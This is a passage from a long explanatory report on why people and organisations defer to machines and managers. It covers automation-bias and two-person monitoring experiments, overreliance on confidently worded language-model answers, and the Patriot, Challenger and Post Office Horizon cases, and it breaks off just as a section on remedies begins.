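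Simulators avoid this problem because researchers can give every crew the same emergency and count the good outcomes as well as the bad. The 25% in the incapacity study is a share of all test flights, whereas the NTSB's 84% is a share of accidents alone. Becker and Ayton describe a more recent simulator study by Behrend and Dehais (2020), in which only about half of 62 airline pilots abandoned a landing when a tailwind required it. Among pilots who were flying, captains and first officers did not differ significantly, but among those monitoring, captains were more likely to call off the landing. First officers may therefore recognise the danger as well as captains do but hesitate to overrule a colleague, although with only 62 pilots the study could easily have missed a modest difference in judgement between the ranks.

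## Do teams catch a machine's mistakes?

Two people often catch hardly more of a machine's mistakes than one person does, because each relies on the other or both rely on the machine. A second person helped more in experiments where each partner expected individual feedback, or where two people searched the same images one after the other. Researchers know much less about what happens when the confident voice in a group is an AI system, because most experiments on that subject test people one at a time.

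### Two chances to notice

Suppose two people check a machine's work and each misses 40% of its errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If some errors are hard for anyone to see, or both people trust the machine for the same reason, their misses will overlap and the pair will do worse. For two people with the same miss rate m,

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

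where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

The 16% figure also depends on each person checking as carefully with a partner as alone. People often put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. The table shows what happens if each person finds 25% fewer errors when working with a partner, and so misses 55% instead of 40%.

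| Two checkers who would each miss 40% alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| Full effort, independent misses | 16% |
| Full effort, correlation of 0.5 | 28% |
| Each finds 25% fewer errors, independent misses | 30% |
| Full effort, identical misses | 40% |
| Each finds 25% fewer errors, correlation of 0.5 | 43% |

In the last row, the pair does worse than one person working alone. But working alongside others can also make people try harder, especially at simple or well-practised tasks, so it takes an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

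### Crews of one and two

Skitka ran such an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the simulated flight task described earlier, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

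Pairs missed about as many unannounced events as individuals did, and followed about as many wrong instructions. The average across pairs and individuals was about 1.85 missed events out of six. If individuals missed events at that rate and the co-pilots in each pair noticed events independently, pairs would have missed only about 0.6. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large, though it could have missed a gap of half an event.

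The set-up may have understated how much a second person can help. A co-pilot who noticed something had to look up from a multiplication problem and tell the pilot, who then had to press a button before the gauge reset. The pairs were also students who had just learned the task, not crews used to working together.

Skitka also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check and that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, which leads to omission and commission errors. The first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Training made no significant difference to omission errors. Skitka et al. (2000) report the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors*.

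The benefit of teaching people about the bias is less certain than it looks. Skitka reports F = 12.80 for the effect of training, but her averages and spreads imply an F of about 3.8. The effect would still be statistically significant, but the gap of 0.72 between the second and third groups would not be. That gap is the best measure of what the lesson about bias added, because both groups were told to check. Even with the lesson, students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

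The lesson may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to watch the gauges all the time.

For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. The prompt had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to work out which instructions to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

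Skitka writes that automation bias also remained a problem for two-person crews of professional pilots in a parallel simulator study at NASA's Ames Research Center. But the study had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduced the errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites two aviation studies that compared teams with individuals. Neither found that teams detected more autopilot failures.

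### Checking less with a partner

Skitka didn't measure how often each student looked at the gauges, so her experiment can't show whether the partners checked less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly in a 2016 experiment, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They gave 36 people, nearly all of them students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. One was to supervise an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings.

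Some participants were solely responsible for this job. Others shared it with a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition, and had instructions not to talk. Those with partners expected the researchers to assess only the team's performance, and a check by either partner counted for both.

Over 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 78% on average, while those with a partner fully checked 59%. The gap widened during the session. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation, so people with a partner may not have realised they were doing less.

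Together, the partners checked 125 diagnoses, or 87%, which was not significantly more than the 78% that one person checked. Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. This evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because with so few pairs, a real gain of nine percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. Still, two people who each checked 78% independently would have covered 95% between them, so the teams lost about half of the possible gain through reduced effort.

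That experiment measured only how much people checked, because the automation never failed. A later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), counted the failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team assessment found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. But when partners expected individual feedback afterwards, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the teams found more failures than individuals.

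A partner usually still helps despite a 25% loss of this kind. If the partners' misses are independent, the loss cancels the whole benefit of having a partner only when one person alone would find at least 89% of the failures. The teams without individual feedback may have gained nothing because people working alone were already that good, because partners tended to miss the same failures, or because the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

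Small crews may also be more reliable than large ones. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes the others about 15% less reliable. In his example, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### One check after another

Hospitals and airports often have a second person repeat a check after the first has finished. In two experiments by Cymek, teams of two working this way got better results than people working alone. Participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms for cancers. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in teams.

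In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign of reduced effort, and teams found more targets than individuals, though they also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent less time searching and raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, but found a similar number of targets. Teams again found more targets than individuals.

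These teams may have done better because searching for rare targets was their only job, while the people monitoring the chemical plant had two other jobs. The search was also hard, which gives each person reason to think that their help matters. The experiments show that a second person can help, but they included no automated aid, so they don't show that a second person protects against a machine's wrong advice.

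People also seem to check less carefully when the previous checker was reliable. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked first, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had people search circuit boards for manufacturing defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. According to Gizmodo, people found fewer defects when they believed that a competent robot had already checked. So an employer who adds a person to catch a machine's errors can't estimate the benefit from how well that person checks alone.

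### Confident wording from language models

Language models express confidence in ordinary words, so people can judge how sure they sound much as they would with a colleague. To test how well this wording matches the models' accuracy, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". Human raters, or software trained on their ratings, then sorted the answers by whether they expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty.

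GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, and two versions of Llama 3.1 were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it hedged. The Llama models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so how sure they sounded did not help a reader judge whether an answer was right.

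Rathi and colleagues then asked how people respond to such wording. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, each with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The reply stopped before the answer, so people had little besides its wording to judge it by.

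People relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Hedging reduced reliance, but less in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, so readers may have treated hedges as politeness. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on statements that express neither certainty nor doubt. That matters because language models seldom express doubt unless asked.

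Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate. For GPT-4o, the result is about 7% in English (66% reliance times an 11% error rate) and about 12% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the two rates came from different sets of questions. It also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one, although in practice they might notice that some answers look odd.

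Relying on a source that is right 85% of the time is often sensible, particularly for a question about an obscure capital city. But when the source sounds nearly certain, people have little reason to check its answers, including the 15% that are wrong. Newer models are more accurate, and how certain they sound may match their accuracy better or worse than it did for these models.

A confident model may also make people surer of themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment, completed by 1,364 people, in which seeing a model's answers and stated confidence appeared to substantially raise people's confidence in their own answers. The main sample excluded 203 people who had been more than 50% confident on most of the questions, so the result mainly applies to people who were unsure to begin with.

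People's confidence can rise even when their answers stay the same. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and considered the same questions in two parts of a session. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Participants said contradictions were one thing they used to judge reliability. For example, ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla had launched its first car in 2008, then changed the year to 2006.

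### Warnings and displays of doubt

If confident wording misleads people, an obvious remedy is for the system to show its doubts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. They could also search the web or follow links. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one of these:

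- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step in the argument
- red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The single score and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere, perhaps because seeing the model's uncertainty in detail felt like a check in itself.

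The three displays differed in their source of information as well as their level of detail. The shading used the probabilities the model assigned to words, while the other two used scores the model gave when asked. Villavicencio and colleagues chose commonly used methods and did not select answers for which the scores were good guides to accuracy. The results therefore show that current displays may not help, but a display that clearly separated right answers from wrong ones might do better.

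The wording of a hedge can matter more than its presence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The first phrase may sound more like a person who might be mistaken.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, general warnings about risk significantly reduced trust in language models. The warnings had no significant effect on people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a model, which averaged 3.85 out of 5 with a warning and 3.97 without. Both results measure feelings rather than behavior, and someone who reports less trust may still accept the next answer.

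### When an AI joins the group

People may give an AI's advice more weight when several systems agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. People relied too heavily on the advice when the panel mostly agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. Each participant faced the panel alone, so the experiments don't show how colleagues argue over an AI's advice.

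*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied 48 people in 12 live groups, each with three "seniors" who formed the majority and one "junior" with less power. An AI supplied counterarguments to the majority's view. This role as a dissenter is nearly the opposite of an AI that sounds surer than everyone else. The design also makes it hard to tell whether any influence came from the strength of the arguments or from the machine's authority.

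None of these experiments measures how much weight a group gives an AI's judgement compared with its members' own, but the voting rule described earlier shows how much it should give. Suppose an AI is 95% sure the answer is yes, while three people are each 70% sure it is no. If all four are calibrated and their errors are independent, yes has a 60% chance of being right, so the group should follow the AI. If the AI is right only 85% of the time when it says it is 95% sure, the chance falls to 31% and the group should overrule it.

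The group therefore needs to know how accurate the AI is on the kind of question at hand, which can be hard to judge from its record on other questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A team that has watched an AI solve a hard problem might therefore reasonably, but wrongly, trust it on an easier one.

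Consulting the same AI before a meeting also makes people's judgments less independent. If two of the three members in the example had simply adopted its answer, the three-to-one majority for yes would reflect only the AI's opinion.

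## How do organisations come to defer to a system or a manager?

Organisations often shape what their staff will defer to long before a particular decision, through how they train people, whom they ask for proof and who bears the consequences of mistakes. This deference can occur with or without an emergency. US Army missile crews in 2003 had a minute or less to decide whether their computer was right, while those debating whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had an evening. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system for years with no deadline at all.

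### Patriot crews and the habit of trusting the system

The Patriot is a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. In *Looking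 Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007), an Army psychologist, puts the time at under ten seconds.

The missing IFF reply added little, because it was already one of the criteria by which the computer classified a track as a hostile missile, but it must have looked like confirmation to the crew. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

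The crew therefore had little contrary evidence to ignore, unlike the pilots who shut down an engine while five other indicators looked normal. The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

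After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a safeguard that contributed to the next loss. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the computer was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough for the system to fire. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the strike killed the pilot.

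People outside the batteries had the strongest evidence against trusting the computer. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never included these findings. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the poor performance of IFF was no surprise after many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers a briefing in which the Army made the same admission and advised units to operate the system manually.

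When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army less cautious. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic mode was the official default. Hawley writes that the Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' training and experience.

Automatic firing suits a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq in 2003 there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, and two of those hit friendly aircraft. Those two errors amount to one per 20,500 friendly flights, but 18% of the engagements. When real targets are so rare, a system that seldom errs can still be wrong in a large share of the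 cases where it recommends firing.

Even a low chance that a missile is real could justify firing. According to class slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a wrong shot would kill ten, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1%. This reasoning fits a ballistic missile aimed at a city or a large base, but it fits the Tornado case less well because the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. If a hit would have killed four soldiers and a wrong shot would kill two airmen, the chance would have to exceed 33%. The Army's training did not distinguish much between the two situations.

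### The Navy's rules for Aegis

The Navy's warship defence system, Aegis, has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but the Navy leaves more of the work to people. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Patriot batteries relied on two people in a van, and the Army's own inquiry criticised their training as "rote drills". In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to investigate. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume that the aircraft was an enemy, which is roughly what the Patriot crew did.

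Greater human control did not stop the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The crew would have done better to defer to the ship's Aegis combat system, which correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. They were also fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and they reported a military aircraft descending.

In December 2024, another Aegis ship, the cruiser *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile during a real attack. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigators found the incident entirely avoidable. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on watch didn't know it was down because nobody had properly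 reported the fault. A larger team can't correct a machine if nobody on it has the information that would expose the error. The sailors on watch also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.

The Navy's approach still seems better suited to catching a false classification, because more people with a wider view have a chance to question it. The Army moved in that direction after 2003 and tested a command post modelled on the one aboard Aegis ships. But shootdowns of friendly aircraft remained frequent in the Army's 2006 trial, where Hawley judged the crews' preparation inadequate. The real shootdowns don't show which service has the safer rules, because the two systems faced different threats. A fair comparison would also need to count how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without firing.

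### The evening before Challenger

The people who doubted that the space shuttle Challenger should launch took part in the decision. On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers. The engineers feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings between the booster segments too stiff to seal the joints quickly, letting hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended launching only if the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. The engineers expected them to be below 30°F the next morning.

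According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour.

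During the break, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then said that the company had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching, without asking the engineers to vote. When the teleconference resumed, nobody in Thiokol's Utah office objected. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, but the NASA managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

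The engineers had better evidence than they managed to present. They pointed out that the worst leak of hot gas had occurred on the coldest flight, at 53°F. NASA's managers replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Both sides were looking mainly at flights with damage, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found a clear link between cold and damage.

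| Temperature of the O-rings | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had nothing to do with the damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. (The chance of some such pattern is a little higher, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.) Nobody made this comparison during the teleconference.

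According to Boisjoly's testimony to the commission, the engineers that evening also had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because neither side can prove its case and the decision follows the starting assumption. Suppose losing the shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and waiting for warmer weather removes the extra risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The engineers couldn't prove that the joint would fail, but they shouldn't have needed to when a disaster would be so much worse than a delay.

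### Did managers overrule engineers, or had the risk become normal?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". This supports the familiar account that managers under schedule pressure overrode engineers who knew better. NASA had already postponed Challenger's flight several times, and Thiokol was negotiating its next booster contract.

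In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA's managers were following their usual rules and did not see themselves as gambling with lives. Engineers first found hot gas eroding an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied the damage and concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it. When later flights brought more damage, engineers and managers repeated the process and accepted a little more each time. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, O-ring damage was a familiar problem, and the engineers who objected to the launch had helped to write the documents explaining why it was tolerable.

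Vaughan also argues that the engineers lost the argument partly because their case fell short of their own profession's standards. NASA expected numbers at its reviews, but Boisjoly had no measurements showing at what temperature the joint would fail, and could say only that colder was "away from goodness". On this account, Mulloy's objections were the kind of hard questioning that contractors expected at any review.

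Her explanation works best for the years before the launch, because simple recklessness can't explain why so many careful people kept approving flights with a joint that was not working as designed. Her explanation is less convincing for the half-hour break, when Thiokol's managers reversed a recommendation without new data, after their main customer had objected to it, and left the engineers who had made it out of the decision. Vaughan allows for this by treating production pressure and deference to hierarchy as part of the culture, but that brings her account quite close to the commission's. Both explanations can be true, since years of accepted damage put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop, and the customer's displeasure made that burden harder to bear.

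Groupthink explains less, because the managers had heard the objections and could hardly have mistaken the engineers' later silence for agreement.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters' debts

Unlike NASA, the Post Office had no deadline comparable to a launch date. In 1999 its branches began using Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

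Sub-postmasters found it easier to pay a shortfall than to dispute it. To keep trading, they had to accept Horizon's figures at the end of each accounting period, and the system gave them no way to record a dispute. Some signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Others phoned the helpline, where staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, so it decided whether its own claims for money were sound.

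Each sub-postmaster could see the errors in only one branch. Fujitsu kept records of known faults and could alter branch accounts remotely, and the Post Office received complaints from across the country. In the autumn of 2010, staff from both organisations discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. Nobody told the lawyers defending Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey. Soon afterwards, a jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

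In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office still defended Horizon in a civil case until 2019, when High Court judge Peter Fraser compared its position to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

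### The presumption that computers work

The law of England and Wales made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer-generated documents from evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. According to the Law Gazette, the Commission thought it served "no useful purpose".

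Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that this presumption can be rebutted. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output has to prove that it was not.

A sub-postmaster with one terminal had little chance of meeting that demand. The other side held the best evidence of a fault, which was in Fujitsu's error records and in complaints from other branches. A defendant could ask for this material, but needed some sign of a fault to show why it was relevant.

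Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption is false. He began researching it after representing a bank customer in a case where the presumption came up only in closing speeches, too late for either side to call evidence about it.

The government has argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the wrongful convictions. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, and section 69 was also weaker than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the reliability of a shop's tills, so a Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon. But a rule that makes the prosecution prove reliability at least gives the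 defence a witness to question and a reason to demand the error records.

Parliament considered changing the rule in early 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". A redrafted amendment in March would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench supported removing the presumption, but Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March and the presumption remained in place. Parallel Parliament records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure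 Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal justice in those countries had continued to function.

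It is hard to decide which computer evidence a rule should cover. The government's 2025 proposals would cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts, but not evidence that a device only records, such as text messages. They put breathalyser readouts in the second group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result. A strict rule covering every device could slow down thousands of routine cases, but a narrow one might leave out another system like Horizon.

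The Post Office opposed the first appeal by a sub-postmaster convicted on evidence from Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June 2026 that its objections were not "right, just or fair".

### Bias or incentives?

The three organisations had little in common, but each made deferring easier than objecting.

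| | Patriot | Challenger | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A minute or less | One evening | Months or years |
| What an objector had to show | That the track was not a missile | That launching was unsafe | That the computer was at fault |
| What objecting could cost | The crew's lives, if the missile was real | Trouble with a major customer | Savings, livelihood or liberty |
| Who could see the pattern of errors | Army testers and researchers | Thiokol and NASA | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
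| Who suffered if the system or manager was wrong | Friendly aircrew | Astronauts | Sub-postmasters |

All three cases are disasters, so they can't show how often such arrangements lead to disaster. Threat-rigidity, the idea that groups fall back on familiar responses when threatened, might explain some of what happened at the missile batteries, but it hardly explains the Post Office's long defence of its software.

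Training and rules are enough to explain the Patriot crews' behaviour, so bias is a poor explanation for it. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shooting and that nobody faced discipline. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army taught them. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command eventually decided against any discipline. Crews risked death if they wrongly held their fire and were fairly unlikely to be punished for firing within the rules.

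Incentives explain even more at the Post Office. Suppose a branch shows a £10,000 shortfall, there is a 20% chance that the computer caused it, and finding out costs £1,000. An investigation would save the sub-postmaster £2,000 on average, not counting any risk of prison. But the Post Office would spend £1,000 and lose an average of £2,000 that it could otherwise collect. Even a manager with no special faith in computers would therefore have had a financial reason not to investigate.

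Contrary evidence also helps to distinguish the two explanations, because someone who trusts a computer out of habit should start to doubt it, while someone who benefits from trusting it may carry on. The Post Office's barrister warned it in 2013, but it kept fighting for six years. A mere failure to check could not explain that, but embarrassment, fear of compensation claims or a sincere belief that the faults were minor could.

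Jurors and judges, by contrast, gained nothing from a wrongful conviction. Some probably assumed that an accounting system used all over the country must be right. But in Skitka's written scenarios, people weighed a computer fairly against gauges that contradicted it when they could see both. The jury in Misra's case never saw what Fujitsu knew, so its verdict is weak evidence of how jurors would have weighed that information against the system's figures.

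Incentives can also produce a record that misleads people who have no stake in the outcome. Some sub-postmasters repaid money they had never taken, and others pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. An investigator who knew only about the repayments and guilty pleas could honestly have concluded that Horizon was reliable.

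## What reduces misplaced deference?

The remedies that work best give people a specific reason for doubt, such as a fault they have seen the aid make or a sign that this answer may be wrong. General reminders to be careful help less. Most remedies slow decisions or make people reject some correct advice, and few experiments measure both the benefits and the drawbacks.

A remedy that simply makes people more stubborn will look good if researchers count only the wrong advice that people resist. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the advice is wrong:

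net gain = share of advice that is wrong × errors avoided − share that is right × right answers lost

Suppose a remedy prevents 20 errors in every 100 decisions where the aid is wrong, but causes 5 in every 100 where the aid is right. It reduces total errors only if the aid is wrong more than 20% of the time. Experimenters often make their aids wrong in a third or half of cases, so a remedy that works in the laboratory can increase errors when used with a product that is nearly always right.

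### Answering before the machine does

The skin diagnosis study described earlier also varied the timing of the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI reports that both physicians and members of the public deferred more when they saw the suggestion before making their own judgement. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw the AI's explanation first.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice should reduce misplaced deference, but it may reduce warranted deference too. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they found the advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

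If answering before seeing the machine's advice makes people equally reluctant to accept right and wrong advice, it improves decisions only where the machine is wrong in more than half of the disagreements in which either the person or the machine is right. In the ear-disease study, the program was usually right when it disagreed with a clinician, so making clinicians more reluctant to accept its advice would have done harm.

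Advice can also come too late to help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions clearly improved physicians' accuracy when given before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly improved it afterwards. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease needs the suggestion early, but one who has already thought of the right disease needs protection from a wrong suggestion, and nobody knows in advance which situation a doctor will be in.

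The case for answering first is stronger when the main danger is an omission error. A radiologist who has to record a finding before seeing the computer's marks has at least searched the whole image. But answering first doesn't work for someone watching a system for hours, because there is no particular moment when they have to give an answer.

### Making people wait

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

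People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these three designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The main comparison combined all three, so it is weaker evidence for the delay alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so those most inclined to accept advice without thinking may gain least from a delay.

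Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to a working day. An employer could require the wait only for cases where the machine is often wrong, but would have to identify them first. The delay also doesn't help people who spend it looking at their phones, or people whose evidence is too ambiguous to resolve with more thought, as with the block creatures in Johnson's experiment.

### Letting people see the aid fail

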